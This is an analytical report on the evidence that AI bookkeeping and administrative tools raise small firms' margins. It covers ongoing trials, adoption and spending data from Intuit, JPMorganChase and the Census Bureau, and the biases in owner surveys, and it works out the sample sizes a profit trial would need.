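No published trial from 2026 appears to have randomly assigned AI bookkeeping or administration to small firms and measured their profits. Several current trials are similar.

The study closest to this question is in Indonesia, where Cirera and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of an AI platform advisor on informal firms in Indonesia*, plan to give firms an AI assistant, ERP software, both or neither. In Chile, Balmaceda and Ronconi (2025), in *AI Training for Micro-Entrepreneurs*, are testing an online course that teaches owners to use AI for record-keeping, financial planning, stock and marketing. Aristidou and colleagues (2025), in *AI Adoption*, are studying British firms that attended a workshop on AI, some of which also get a year of free AI tools. Karim (2026), in *Why Don't Small Firms Adopt Analytics?*, plans to give American shopkeepers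 reports based on their own sales data.

| Trial | Firms | What the groups receive | Financial outcomes | Planned end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cirera and colleagues | 600 unregistered firms | AI assistant, ERP software, both or neither | Sales and profit | July 2027 |
| Balmaceda and Ronconi | About 900 very small firms | AI course or nothing | Revenue and profit | October 2026 |
| Aristidou and colleagues | 300–400 small and medium-sized firms | Workshop; workshop and AI tools; or both with consulting | Revenue | December 2027 |
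| Karim | About 300 shop operators | Weekly summary; timed prompts; prompts and personal support; or nothing | Revenue and gross margin | January 2028 |

The Chilean trial tests a course, so the owners still do the work themselves, with help from AI. Its final survey was due about six months after the course began in October 2025, but no results appear to be available yet.

The British trial tests something closer to what a typical small firm would buy, but only about 50 firms will get the AI tools alone, and another 50 will get the tools and nine months of consulting. The researchers will check what firms report against official company records. An earlier version of their plan also included costs and productivity, but the current one lists revenue, new products and number of employees. If firms with AI tools spend less on accounting but sell the same amount, the trial could miss the benefit.

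Karim points out that experiments on how small firms adopt technology have been run almost entirely in developing countries, and that nobody has run one on ordinary owner-run shops in a rich country. His trial, in Tennessee, Arkansas and Mississippi, was due to start on November 17. It is one of the few designed to measure a margin, but it measures gross margin, which does not include savings on bookkeeping. The trial could show whether better information leads shopkeepers to order and price their goods more profitably.

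The Indonesian trial has the most useful design for questions about the back office. Comparing firms that have both tools with those that have only ERP software will show what the AI assistant adds to the software. Comparing the assistant alone with the software alone will show which does more for a firm that has neither. Comparisons with the untreated group will be harder to interpret, because firms that get the tools also get messages about registering their business and about how they compare with others in their industry.

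The firms in the trial are informal, so the assistant has less paperwork to remove. An unregistered food stall, unlike a plumbing company, has no company tax return to prepare and probably little formal payroll. The trial also encourages firms to register, which may bring new taxes and fees that could lower profit even if the software works well. Owners will report their own sales and profits, and those who start using the software may count them more accurately. If their old estimates were too high, more accurate records could make profit appear to fall.

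## What do payroll, bank and survey data show about small firms that use AI?

The randomised experiments each covered a few hundred small firms. Banks, payroll companies and statistical offices have data on thousands or even millions of firms, but those firms chose for themselves whether to use AI. Their data are good evidence of how many small firms use AI and what they pay for it, but weaker evidence of how AI affects a firm's results, because firms that are already growing may also be quicker to try new software.

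### How many small firms use AI?

Estimates of the share of American firms that use AI range from 12 to 87 percent, depending mostly on what counts as using it. Intuit QuickBooks' *2026 AI Impact Report* (2026) found that 77 percent of the American owners and managers surveyed in January used AI for their business at least once a month, up from 48 percent in July 2024. Intuit QuickBooks' *Small Business Insights* (2026) put the share at 87 percent in October. Yet only 12 percent of the 4.3 million American firms in Intuit's records had paid for a standalone AI subscription at any time between 2021 and 2025.

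The survey counts free chatbots and AI built into other software, which the payment records leave out. People who answer the survey may also be keener on AI than the average customer. Among Intuit's American customers who had answered its surveys, 18 percent of firms owned by men and 17 percent of those owned by women had paid for AI, compared with 12 percent of all firms.

JPMorganChase Institute's *Understanding the use of AI among small businesses* (2026) covers 4.6 million American firms with Chase business accounts. By the end of 2025, 17.7 percent of them had paid for an AI service at least once, up from 5.2 percent in 2023. The Institute counted more than 500 tools, including specialised marketing software, which may explain why its share is slightly higher than Intuit's.

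The broadest sample comes from the US Census Bureau. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) uses answers from about 117,000 employers of all sizes, roughly a tenth of those the bureau asked. Between November 2025 and January 2026, 18 percent of firms used AI in at least one business function. Those firms employed 32 percent of workers, because large firms use AI more.

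| Data | What counts as use | Share of US firms |
|---|---|---|
| Intuit's survey, January 2026 | Any AI tool, at least once a month | 77% |
| Bonney and colleagues | AI in any business function | 18% |
| JPMorganChase Institute | Ever paid for an AI service, 2019–2025 | 17.7% |
| Intuit's payment records | Ever paid for a standalone subscription, 2021–2025 | 12% |

Small changes in question wording can greatly change the measured rate of AI use. The Census Bureau asked about AI used in "producing goods or services" until November 2025, when it broadened the question to any business function, according to a Federal Reserve (2026) note. TechInformed reports that the share of firms reporting AI use had reached about 10 percent under the old question and averaged about 18 percent under the new one by the end of the year. A plumber who has a chatbot polish one email a month counts as a regular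 user in Intuit's survey but might well answer no to either Census question.

Use has grown since then. Just over 21 percent of American businesses reported using AI in the second quarter of 2026, according to a government working paper cited by TechInformed.

Plumbing companies are probably much less likely than the average small firm to have paid for AI. In construction, the industry that includes them, 8.9 percent of the bank's customers and 7 percent of Intuit's had ever paid for it, compared with 39.3 and 32 percent in the information industry. By the end of 2025, 26.1 percent of the bank's customers with employees had paid for AI, compared with 15.3 percent of those without. The gap remained when the Institute compared firms with similar revenue, which suggests that sole owners may lack the time to set up AI more than the money to pay for it.

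### What do they pay?

In 2025, the median firm paying for AI spent about $28 a month, and a quarter of paying firms spent around $90 or more. Firms that first paid for AI in 2024 started at a median of about $20 a month and were spending $29 by 2025. Those that first paid in 2019 started at about $50 and had reached roughly $90.

A $28 monthly subscription costs as much as 56 minutes of an office manager's time at $30 an hour. An owner has good reason to keep it if it saves one paid hour a month, so firms may spend little and keep subscribing even when the savings are very small.

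Intuit found that 86 percent of the American firms that paid for AI in 2024 also paid in 2025. This is a limited measure of loyalty because Intuit counts a firm as continuing if it made payments in both years, so one that subscribed in November 2024 and cancelled in January 2025 would qualify.

Neither set of payment records separates back-office AI from other AI. The bank sorts AI services into categories such as generative AI, marketing and customer relationship management, but has no category for bookkeeping. Both sources also leave out AI that comes with another product, so a firm that lets Intuit's Accounting Agent or Xero's JAX reconcile its bank account may appear never to have bought AI. The records end in 2025, months before OpenAI launched its dots.

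By May, the reports in the JPMorganChase Institute's *Small Business in the Age of AI* (2026) series had covered only which firms adopt AI and how much they spend on it. Bank data also record money entering and leaving accounts, so they might eventually show whether firms that pay for AI keep more of their revenue.

### Most of the use is outside the back office

Bonney and colleagues found that 52 percent of firms with AI used it in sales and marketing, 45 percent in strategy and business development and 41 percent in IT. The survey asked about 15 functions, including finance and human resources (Grundy and Breaux, 2026, *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*), but neither of those was among the top three. Fifty-seven percent of firms with AI used it in three functions or fewer.

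Intuit's respondents reported more use of AI for office work. From April 2025 to January 2026, an average of 45 percent of American users had AI help with marketing, 36 percent with customer service and 35 percent with administration. Only 16 percent used it for managing employees, the category closest to rotas and payroll.

In January, bookkeeping entered the top three uses of AI among American firms, with 35 percent of AI users reporting it. If 77 percent of firms use AI, that is about 27 percent of all firms. Intuit thinks the figure probably reflects AI in software these firms already had, rather than a switch to AI-only bookkeeping. For example, an owner who accepts the category QuickBooks suggests for a receipt could truthfully report using AI for bookkeeping. By October, bookkeeping was no longer in the top three.

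Firms still do a lot of copying that agents could take over. In the October survey, 51 percent of American firms managed their finances with spreadsheets and 28 percent kept some records with pen and paper. When Intuit asked where AI would help most with paying bills, 40 percent chose reminders and 38 percent chose data entry.

Few firms use AI to do whole jobs. Two-thirds of the AI users in the Census survey said it only helped people with their tasks. Among those that had used it to replace tasks, 71 percent had replaced a small number. Any study that compares firms with and without AI therefore mostly measures the effects of using it for marketing copy, customer replies and drafting, with a little bookkeeping.

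### What do owners say AI has done?

Intuit asks firms that use AI what it has changed. The American answers were mostly positive, although Intuit's October summary doesn't cover every question.

| Effect that respondents attributed to AI | January 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue rose | 43% | 59% |
| Revenue fell | 2% | – |
| Costs fell | 29% | – |
| Costs rose | 17% | – |
| Workdays became shorter | 27% | 24% |
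| Workdays became longer | 8% | 20% |
| Employment rose | 17% | 33% |
| Employment fell | 4% | 5% |

The answers on costs come closest to measuring savings in cash. About 54 percent of American firms using AI reported no change or didn't know, and about three reported higher costs for every five that reported lower ones. In Britain, 27 percent reported lower costs and 24 percent reported higher ones. The answers don't include amounts, so an owner who saved $10 a month counts the same as one who left a clerk's post empty. The change in margins therefore can't be calculated from them.

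The share of respondents reporting shorter working days exceeded the share reporting longer days by 19 percentage points in January, but by only four points in October. Different people answer each survey, which may explain part of the change. Owners may also be filling the time saved with new work, or spending it on setting up and checking the tools.

Intuit also reports that 78 percent of American users said AI had improved their productivity. Respondents rated its effect from 1 (very unhelpful) to 5 (very helpful), with 3 as neutral. A note under the chart describes the values as the "top three responses", which are 3, 4 and 5 on this scale, so the 78 percent may include people who noticed no difference.

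If it does, however, the other 22 percent must have found AI unhelpful, which is hard to believe when only 2 percent thought it had reduced their revenue. The same phrase appears under Intuit's chart of daily, weekly and monthly use, where it makes sense. Somebody may have copied it to the productivity chart by mistake, but the published figures don't settle the question.

The growth in that figure, from 46 percent in July 2024, is more clearly misleading, because Intuit seems to have asked nearly everyone about productivity at first and only AI users later. The productivity chart uses 28,914 answers from four countries. Intuit's charts of revenue and costs, which start in April 2025 and cover only AI users, use 12,742. The difference of 16,172 is almost the same as the number of people who took the first three surveys, 16,258.

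A fairer comparison would use all firms in both years. If 77 percent of firms use AI and 78 percent of those find it helpful, then 60 percent of all firms find it helpful, and the increase since July 2024 is about 14 percentage points instead of 32. The October figures, 87 and 73 percent, give about 64 percent.

Bolfek, Rajko and Bolfek (2026) reported similarly positive results from a smaller academic survey in *The Economic Effects of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Small and Medium-Sized Enterprises*. They sent a questionnaire to 228 firms and linked AI use to higher labour productivity and lower operating costs. But firms reported both their AI use and their results in the same questionnaire, so managers' enthusiasm for AI could by itself explain the link.

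### Gusto's study of exposed jobs

Payroll records avoid some of these problems because they don't rely on anyone's memory or judgment. Gusto, an American payroll company, has published two studies that use them. The first, *The Reality of AI's Impact on Small Businesses*, followed about 7,700 firms for nearly three years.

Gusto measured AI exposure, a score for how much of a job's work AI could speed up, whether or not anyone uses AI for it. Accountants and customer service staff score high, while plumbers and electricians score low. It averaged the scores of everyone on a firm's payroll. When a firm's average rose by 10 percentage points, its monthly revenue six months later was about 2.2 percent higher than otherwise expected. For a typical firm in the sample, that is $53,800 a year, which implies annual revenue of about $2.4 million.

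A firm can raise its exposure without using AI. Suppose that in the ten-person plumbing company, the seven plumbers and the apprentice each score 5 percent, the owner 30 percent and the office manager 60 percent, for an average of 13 percent. Hiring three more office staff at 60 percent would raise the average to nearly 24 percent. An owner would probably do this only when expecting a lot more work, so higher revenue six months later would not be surprising.

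Higher revenue would not necessarily mean higher profit. A 2.2 percent increase would bring in another $33,000 a year for a company with revenue of $1.5 million. Three office workers earning the trade's average pay of $47,980 would cost about $144,000 a year.

Successful back-office automation would lower a company's AI exposure on this measure. If an agent took over all the office manager's work and the manager left, the company's average exposure would fall from 13 to about 8 percent.

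Gusto's employment figures may be more relevant. From January 2023 to November 2025, total employment at its small-business customers grew by 9.6 percent, but employment in highly exposed jobs, such as administrative assistants, grew by only 3.4 percent. Employment fell among workers aged 22 to 28 in those jobs. This pattern is consistent with growing firms using AI instead of hiring another clerk, but also with demand for software developers, another highly exposed group, weakening for reasons unrelated to AI.

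### Do firms that adopt AI hire more?

Gusto's second study, *Small Businesses that Adopted AI Are Hiring Faster* (2026), combines an April 2025 survey with the company's payroll records. It is a matched comparison, which compares adopters with similar non-adopters over time, without random assignment. The sample had 1,593 firms that said they used generative AI and 669 that knew about it but had not adopted it.

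Gusto compared each adopter, starting from the quarter before adoption, with firms that did not adopt AI or adopted it later. If an adopter grew from 20 to 22 employees while similar firms grew from 20 to 20.6, the estimated effect would be 7 percent, which is roughly what Gusto found after a year. The two groups had been growing at similar rates before adoption, which makes the comparison more believable.

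Firms with fewer than ten employees grew by about 10 percent more than comparable firms, and Gusto measured no effect at those with 10 to 24. The plumbing company, with nine people on its payroll besides the owner, would be in the first group until its next hire. Gusto attributes the difference to the owner's time, which it says is the scarcest resource in the smallest firms, whereas larger firms already have ways to protect it. This is plausible, but the published summary gives no margins of error, so it is hard to judge how different the two groups really are.

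Most of the new employees were people who did the firm's main work, such as therapists, teachers, technicians and cooks. Some were front-desk and administrative staff. This would fit owners using AI to get through paperwork and then taking on more customers.

The growth Gusto found among firms using AI would also fit owners who had decided to expand and therefore both hired people and tried AI. Similar past growth doesn't rule this out, because a plan made this spring wouldn't appear in last year's payroll. Firms that used AI only for everyday tasks grew as much as those that had built it deeply into their operations. If AI were causing the growth, heavier users should probably have gained more. Gusto describes the result as a correlation.

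Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026), in *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs*, matched payments made through Ramp, a spending-software company, to employment records for 21,559 American firms. They counted a firm as an adopter once it had spent at least $100 a month on AI for three months in a row. The third of adopters that spent the most on AI per employee had 10.2 percent more staff over the next two years than similar firms that adopted later. The other two-thirds showed no clear change.

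The typical small firm in the bank's data spends $28 a month on AI, too little to count as an adopter. The gains came mainly from firms in the information industry, and adopters had been growing faster than other firms before they bought AI. Kharazian and colleagues reduced that problem by comparing adopters with firms that adopted later, but a firm may start spending heavily when it expects to grow. Heavy spenders added administrative staff too, so there is no sign that they were cutting their back offices.

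Hiring is weak evidence about margins. Suppose the plumbing company's payroll of $600,000 grows by 7 percent, or $42,000, and the company spends half of each extra dollar of revenue on parts and other purchases. Revenue then has to rise by $84,000, or 5.6 percent, to keep profit the same, and by 7 percent to keep the operating margin at 10 percent. Neither Gusto nor Kharazian and colleagues measured profit.

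### What finance chiefs and other executives report

Researchers outside the software industry have found smaller effects. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 69 percent of their firms used AI, but nine in ten executives said it had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years.

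That result seems to clash with Intuit's 78 percent because the questions were different. Intuit asked AI users whether AI had helped their own productivity, while Yotzov and colleagues asked about the whole firm. The executives they surveyed used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. An owner who saves half an hour a week on emails could say both that AI is helpful and that it has not changed the firm.

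In *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) asked 734 finance executives to quantify the changes caused by AI. The median small firm, which they define as one with fewer than 500 employees, expected to spend $12,500 on AI in 2026, about 37 times the median in the bank's data.

Executives at these firms estimated that in 2025 AI raised revenue by about 0.5 percent and operating costs other than labour by 0.2 percent, on average. They reported almost no change in labour costs or employment. They thought output per worker had risen by 1.7 percent, about three times what their own figures for revenue and employment imply. Baslandze and colleagues suggest that better quality and faster work may take time to bring in revenue. Some executives may also have been too optimistic.

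The study doesn't calculate the effect on margins, but its figures allow a rough estimate. For the firm with revenue of $1 million, a 10 percent margin and, say, $500,000 of operating costs other than labour, the unrounded averages of 0.54 and 0.16 percent add $5,400 to revenue and $800 to costs. If nothing else changes, the margin rises to 10.4 percent. But the executives may not have counted the parts and labour needed for the extra sales as costs of AI. If the firm keeps only 20 cents of each extra dollar of revenue after paying for them, the margin stays at almost exactly 10 percent.

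Cheaper office work doesn't seem to explain much of the gain. Firms that invested in AI to develop products reported about 0.8 percentage points more productivity growth in 2025 than firms for which that aim mattered less. The difference was about the same for firms that invested to reach and serve customers. For firms that wanted to reduce labour costs, it was 0.2 points, which is too small to distinguish from zero. These comparisons are based on why firms invested, which may not match how they used the tools. An owner may buy AI for marketing and end up using it for invoices.

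The executives expected AI to change office and administrative work, and they mentioned replacement about twice as often as improvement. The expected cuts in routine clerical work were larger at big firms, which can more easily remove whole posts.

In the Census data used in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, firms that used AI more broadly tended to report better business performance, but this may be because strong firms can afford more experiments. Only 2 percent of firms using AI reported that it had reduced employment. Reductions were more common at firms that used AI in more functions. The survey can't show whether the remaining staff cost less or earned more for the firm.

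### European productivity and listed firms' margins

Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, in *AI adoption, productivity and employment*, tried to better isolate the effects of AI adoption using data on more than 12,000 European and American firms. They assigned each European firm the adoption rate of similar American firms, rather than relying on its own choice to adopt AI. A European firm's success doesn't cause American firms to adopt AI, so this method removes some of the bias that arises when successful firms choose AI. It doesn't remove the effects of trends shared by the same industry on both continents.

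Slashdot's *Study of 12,000 EU Firms Finds AI's Productivity Gains Are Real* reports that AI adoption raises labour productivity by an estimated 4 percent on average, with the gains going mainly to medium and large firms. It also reports that 24 percent of small firms used AI, compared with 45 percent of large ones. A small firm therefore can't assume that the 4 percent average applies to it, or that higher productivity would mean higher profit.

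Rice and Guerrini (2026), in *Corporate AI Adoption and Firm-level Outcomes*, measure margins, but in publicly listed companies. They used a language model to search transcripts of investor calls for signs that a company was actually using AI. They then paired 1,296 adopters with companies that had never adopted AI but were in the same sector and had similar size, growth and profitability.

The measure is the EBITDA margin, which is profit before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation as a share of revenue. From the last quarter of 2022, when ChatGPT came out, adopters' margins were 2.2 percentage points higher than expected. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.1 to +4.5 points, so the gain is just short of statistical significance at the 5 percent level.

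If AI caused the gain, the margins of adopters and their partners should have moved together before adoption. Rice and Guerrini's test suggests they did not (p = 0.030), so some of the difference may have begun before the companies used AI. Over the whole period since 2010, one of their methods gives a fall in margins of 2.3 points and another gives a rise of 0.6, but neither result is statistically significant.

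In the earlier example, back-office AI raised the $1 million firm's margin by 0.5 points. Rice and Guerrini's estimate has a standard error of 1.2 points, so their study could easily miss a real gain of that size.

Another study of public companies looked for signs of AI adoption in public information such as job advertisements. None of these signs had a significant link to operating margins, according to Help Net Security's *When companies get specific about AI, revenue growth looks different*.

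Profits may fall at first. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) used Census data from 2017 and 2021 to study AI in American factories. They found that AI reduced productivity and profitability in the short run, especially at older businesses, before longer-term gains. Those factories were changing their production lines and buying robots. A plumbing company that connects an AI agent to its accounting package has far less to change, so its early losses should be smaller.

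## Why are the estimates weak, and what study would be strong enough?

Owners who use AI tend to report large gains, while payroll records and company accounts show small ones or none. Part of this difference comes from flaws that many studies share, most of which exaggerate the benefit, though a few hide it. Almost every study also has too few firms to detect a realistic change in profit.

### Faults that exaggerate the gain

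People who are asked how much time AI saves them have to guess how long the work would have taken without it. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), at the AI evaluation organisation METR, tested such guesses in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks from software projects they knew well, and a random draw decided whether they could use AI on each task. They expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20 percent, but the tasks took 19 percent longer with AI.

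Programming tools have improved so much that the slowdown no longer applies, but people probably still have difficulty judging their own speed. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers about their gains from AI. The median answer was that AI made them three times as fast but only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable to their employers. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains in value.

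Some gains reported in surveys are too large to believe. *Main Street Meets Machine Learning* (Bowen, 2025), which uses a survey of 1,480 owners on the payroll platform Gusto, reports that four in five firms using generative AI raised their productivity by at least 20 percent, and that over 40 percent saw revenue grow by at least 20 percent. Yet only 22 percent of these firms used AI regularly. Finance executives at small firms, by comparison, put AI's effect on revenue at about 0.5 percent.

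Gusto's more detailed figures don't fit its headline figure of 80 percent. Fifteen percent of the firms using AI had a policy on it. Of those, 33 percent gained more than 20 percent in productivity, compared with 15 percent of firms without a policy. Together, that means about 18 percent of all users made gains that large. The same calculation for firms with and without AI training gives about 43 percent. The headline may count every firm that reported any gain, since more than 80 percent of firms with only one to four uses for AI reported one.

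A few extreme answers can also distort an average. If 98 owners report a gain of 2 percent and two report 900 percent, the average is about 20 percent. METR examined seven people who had reported a gain in value of ten times or more on at least two questions. It could see the work of only two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. Extreme answers affect the median less, but it will still be too high if most people exaggerate a little.

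Other surveys sample an unusual group of firms. Goldman Sachs' *AI Presents a Major Opportunity for Small Businesses* (2026) reports that 76 percent of small businesses use AI and that 93 percent of those users see a positive impact. The 1,256 respondents had all taken part in the bank's 10,000 Small Businesses programme, which trains owners who apply because they want to grow. Such owners are probably keener than most to try new tools. At about the same time, 18 percent of firms in the Census Bureau's much broader survey used AI, although differences in question wording explain some of that gap.

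If owners who gained from AI are more likely to answer a survey, a larger sample doesn't remove the bias, and neither does a random mailing list when few people reply. METR's response rate was about 2 percent among people it emailed. Suppose a researcher writes to 10,000 owners, of whom 2,000 have gained from AI. If 5 percent of those owners reply and 1 percent of the others do, the researcher gets 100 replies from owners who gained and 80 from the rest. The published share of owners who gained would be 56 percent, when the true share is 20 percent.

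Figures from companies that sell AI can also pass into research. Agbaakin (2025), in *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence as a Strategic Growth Catalyst*, writes that automated bookkeeping can cut accounting costs "by up to 50%". His only source is a 2024 article by SuperAGI, a company that sells AI software. The title of that article gives savings of up to 30 percent, and for operational costs rather than accounting costs. Agbaakin doesn't explain which firms saved half or how anybody measured it. He also cites the article for savings on purchasing and labour.

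"Up to" also allows for any smaller saving, including none, and an owner who overlooks this could make an expensive mistake. For a firm with revenue of $1 million that spends 1.2 percent of it on accountants and other professionals, halving that bill would add 0.6 percentage points to the operating margin, more than the total gain in the earlier example.

### Why time saved on tasks doesn't add up to output

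Even an accurate measure of time saved can overstate the benefit, because people change what they do when a task takes less time. METR (2026) illustrates this with a programmer, but the same numbers fit an office manager who spends four hours a day on phone calls and four on quotes, with each call or quote taking an hour. An AI agent halves the time per quote, so the manager now makes four calls and writes eight quotes a day. With the agent, the old day's work would take six hours instead of eight, a gain of 33 percent. The new day's work takes eight hours but would have taken 12 without AI, which looks like a gain of 50 percent.

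Under simple assumptions, the gain in value lies between the two. The range is much wider when AI speeds up one task enormously. If the office manager has an agent write a weekly report on van costs that would have taken ten hours by hand, a survey could record nine or ten hours saved, even though the firm would never have paid for the report.

The value of extra office work also depends on the rest of the firm. In a note on AI research, METR (2026) uses a standard economic formula that can be adapted to a plumbing company:

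*Y* = [*w* × *A*ʳ + (1 − *w*) × *B*ʳ]^(1/*r*), where *r* = (*e* − 1) / *e*.

*Y* is the firm's output, *A* is office work, *B* is plumbing and *w* is the weight of office work. The elasticity *e* measures how easily one kind of work can replace the other. Suppose office work has a weight of 10 percent and an agent doubles the amount of it the firm gets done. Output rises by 10 percent if the two kinds of work are perfect substitutes, by 7.2 percent if *e* is 1 and by 5.3 percent if *e* is 0.5. As *e* approaches zero, the gain disappears. Extra invoices can't replace boiler repairs, so *e* is probably close to zero for a plumbing company with a full order book. The agent can still save the company money by reducing the paid hours needed for the same office work.

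### Early adopters are different

Comparing firms that chose AI with firms that didn't can make AI appear to affect growth even when it doesn't. Suppose half of all firms plan to expand and will grow by 10 percent, while the rest will grow by 2 percent. If 60 percent of the expanding firms buy AI and 20 percent of the others do, adopters will grow by 8 percent on average and non-adopters by about 4.7 percent. The difference of 3.3 points comes entirely from the owners' plans.

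The bias can also make AI look harmful, since a firm in trouble may buy an agent because it can't afford a clerk, and then have poor results. Bias in AI's favor is probably more common, because adopters in Ramp's records had been growing faster than other firms before they bought AI.

### Faults that hide a gain

An experiment can underestimate the benefit of AI if keen users refuse to take part. METR started a second trial of programmers in August 2025, with 57 people and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that the ten programmers from the first trial were 18 percent faster with AI and the 47 new ones were 4 percent faster. The margins of error for both groups included no effect.

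The true gains were probably larger. Some programmers declined to join because they didn't want to work without AI, although METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One participant finished none of the tasks that prohibited AI. A bookkeeping trial could have the same problem, because an owner whose agent already reconciles the bank account has little reason to do it manually again for a year.

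Results also go out of date quickly. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to make a program run faster, using one of two randomly assigned Claude models. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match the eight-hour results of those using the older Opus 4.6. Bookkeeping may not have sped up by as much, but the Kenyan, Danish and Copilot results all come from tools that predate both models. METR also notes that most of the relevant experiments date from 2024 or earlier and most of the surveys from 2025 or later. Some of the gap between experimental and survey results may therefore reflect better AI rather than exaggeration.

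Short studies can also miss gains if profits fall before they rise, as they did in the American factories. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, sees no evidence of AI in the profit margins of large American companies outside the seven technology giants (Fortune, 2026). He thinks the gains may take time to appear, or may not exist. A six-month study can't show which is true.

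Owners' estimates are probably too high, and experiments with older tools probably understate the time current agents can save. These errors don't cancel out, because they affect different studies. Owners can learn little about profit from either kind of study.

### How many firms would a profit trial need?

Profit is hard to study even in a perfectly run experiment because it varies so much between firms. Suppose a trial has two groups of *n* firms, and the standard deviation of their margins is *s*. Chance alone makes the difference between the two group averages vary with a standard error of *s* × √(2/*n*). At the usual 5 percent level, researchers treat a difference as real if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. To have an 80 percent chance of passing that test (80 percent power), the true effect *d* must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in total. Solving for *n* gives

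*n* ≈ 15.7 × (*s* / *d*)².

Detecting an effect half as large therefore requires four times as many firms. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) applies the same method to a job-training programme, where detecting a $2,000 rise in earnings takes about 282 people in total.

A standard deviation of 15 points is a reasonable starting assumption for small firms' margins, but it may be too low. The middle half of the small Canadian plumbing and heating contractors had net margins between 1.1 and 27.0 percent. If margins followed a bell curve, that range would imply a standard deviation of about 19 points. Differences in how owners pay themselves account for some of the spread.

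| Standard deviation of margins | Firms per group, 2-point gain | 1-point gain | Half-point gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 390 | 1,600 | 6,300 |
| 15 points | 880 | 3,500 | 14,100 |
| 19 points | 1,400 | 5,700 | 22,700 |

The Kenyan experiment had 640 firms in two groups. With a standard deviation of 15 points in margins, a trial of that size could reliably detect only a change of 3.3 points or more. A contractor that spends 4 percent of its revenue on the back office would have to eliminate most of that work to gain that much. A null result would not rule out a half-point gain.

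### Measuring profit more than once

A study needs fewer firms if it measures each one repeatedly. McKenzie (2012), in *Beyond baseline and follow-up*, pointed out that most experiments in economics use one survey before the treatment and one after. That suits test scores, which change little from year to year, but a firm's profit can be high one month and low the next. Averaging profit over several months removes part of this noise.

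Averaging *m* months of each firm's results multiplies the required number of firms by (1 + (*m* − 1) × *c*) / *m*, where *c* is the correlation between any two months. *Your RCT Has a Power Problem* (Lewis, 2026), a summary of McKenzie's work, gives correlations of 0.16 to 0.39 for monthly business profits in developing countries. If the correlation is 0.25 and the 15-point standard deviation describes a single month's margin, detecting a 1-point gain takes 3,500 firms per group with one month of data, 1,500 with four months and 1,100 with twelve. Detecting a half-point gain takes 4,400 firms per group even with twelve months of data.

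The saving is smaller if 15 points is the standard deviation of a whole year's margin, because the annual figure already averages the months. McKenzie explains in the World Bank's *Collecting more rounds of data to boost power* that extra rounds help only if they cover a longer period or reduce measurement error. Splitting a year's accounts into twelve parts does neither, so a trial with complete ledgers would need a second year of data to gain much power.

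The formula also assumes that a firm's January figures resemble its December figures no more than they resemble those from the previous June. Burlig, Preonas and Woerman (2020), in *Panel data and experimental design*, show that this rarely holds in real data. Researchers who ignore this tend to recruit more firms than they need for short studies and far too few for long ones. Burlig and colleagues recommend estimating the correlations between months from existing records before choosing the sample size, which an accounting software company could do with its customers' old ledgers.

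Those ledgers would also show each firm's margin before the trial. Adjusting for last year's margin reduces the number of firms needed by a share equal to the square of its correlation with this year's margin, which is about 6 percent if the correlation is 0.25 and 49 percent if it is 0.7. At a correlation of 0.25, subtracting last year's margin from this year's would raise the number needed by half compared with making no adjustment.

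### A feasible trial

A practical trial could recruit 3,000 firms with 2 to 20 staff that already use the same accounting software. It would offer a randomly chosen half a bookkeeping agent with set-up help, and make the other half the same offer a year later. The waiting firms could use any tools they liked in the meantime, so owners would have less reason to refuse to take part. The trial would therefore measure what the offer adds to normal practice.

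All the firms should start in the same month and agree beforehand to share their ledgers for the full year, even if they stop using the agent. In simulations, *Beyond the Illusion of Power* (2026) found that researchers can allow for correlation between repeated measurements, but can't recover the precision they lose when participants drop out or start at different times. Dropouts could also bias the result if the owners who leave are the ones whose agents made serious errors in the books.

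| What to record | Source | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Paid office hours and overtime | Payroll | Did the firm pay for less office work? |
| Bookkeeping and software fees | Ledger | Did its other office bills fall? |
| Owner's hours on paperwork | Daily log in one random week a month | Did the owner get time back? |
| Revenue and operating profit | Ledger, bank records and tax return | Did the firm earn more? |
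| Late filings, wrong payments and corrections | Ledger and an outside accountant | What did mistakes cost? |

The ledger alone isn't enough because better record-keeping can change a firm's reported profit without changing what it earns, as in the Indonesian trial. Accountants who don't know which firms had the agent should therefore prepare both groups' year-end figures by the same rules.

As in the Copilot experiment, the main comparison should include every firm that received the offer. If 60 percent of them use the agent, the smallest effect on users that the trial can detect is about 1.7 times what it would be if all of them did. The next table shows what a trial with 1,500 firms per group could detect with one year of results. The standard deviations are assumptions that the researchers would need to replace with estimates from real ledgers and a small pilot.

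| Outcome | Standard deviation | Smallest detectable effect of the offer | Effect on users, if 60% use the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating margin | 15 points | 1.5 points | 2.6 points |
| Office costs as a share of revenue, excluding the agent | 3 points | 0.3 points | 0.5 points |
| Owner's weekly paperwork | 5 hours | 0.5 hours | 0.9 hours |

The trial would probably not detect a half-point rise in margin like the one in the earlier illustrative firm. But it could detect that firm's 0.8-point fall in office costs, which the researchers could compare with the known price of the agent. The main outcomes should therefore be office costs and owners' hours. Margin should be a secondary outcome, because the trial could clearly detect only a very large effect on it.

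An accounting software company could run a trial large enough to measure margins by giving a new agent to randomly chosen customers first. Fewer firms would use the agent without set-up help. If 36 percent did, about the share of regular users in the Copilot experiment, a margin gain of half a percentage point among users would average 0.18 points across all the firms given the agent. Detecting that would take about 109,000 firms in each of two groups, which together make up roughly 4 percent of Xero's 5 million customers. Because the company would have an interest in the result, outside researchers would need access to the data and a public plan registered in advance.

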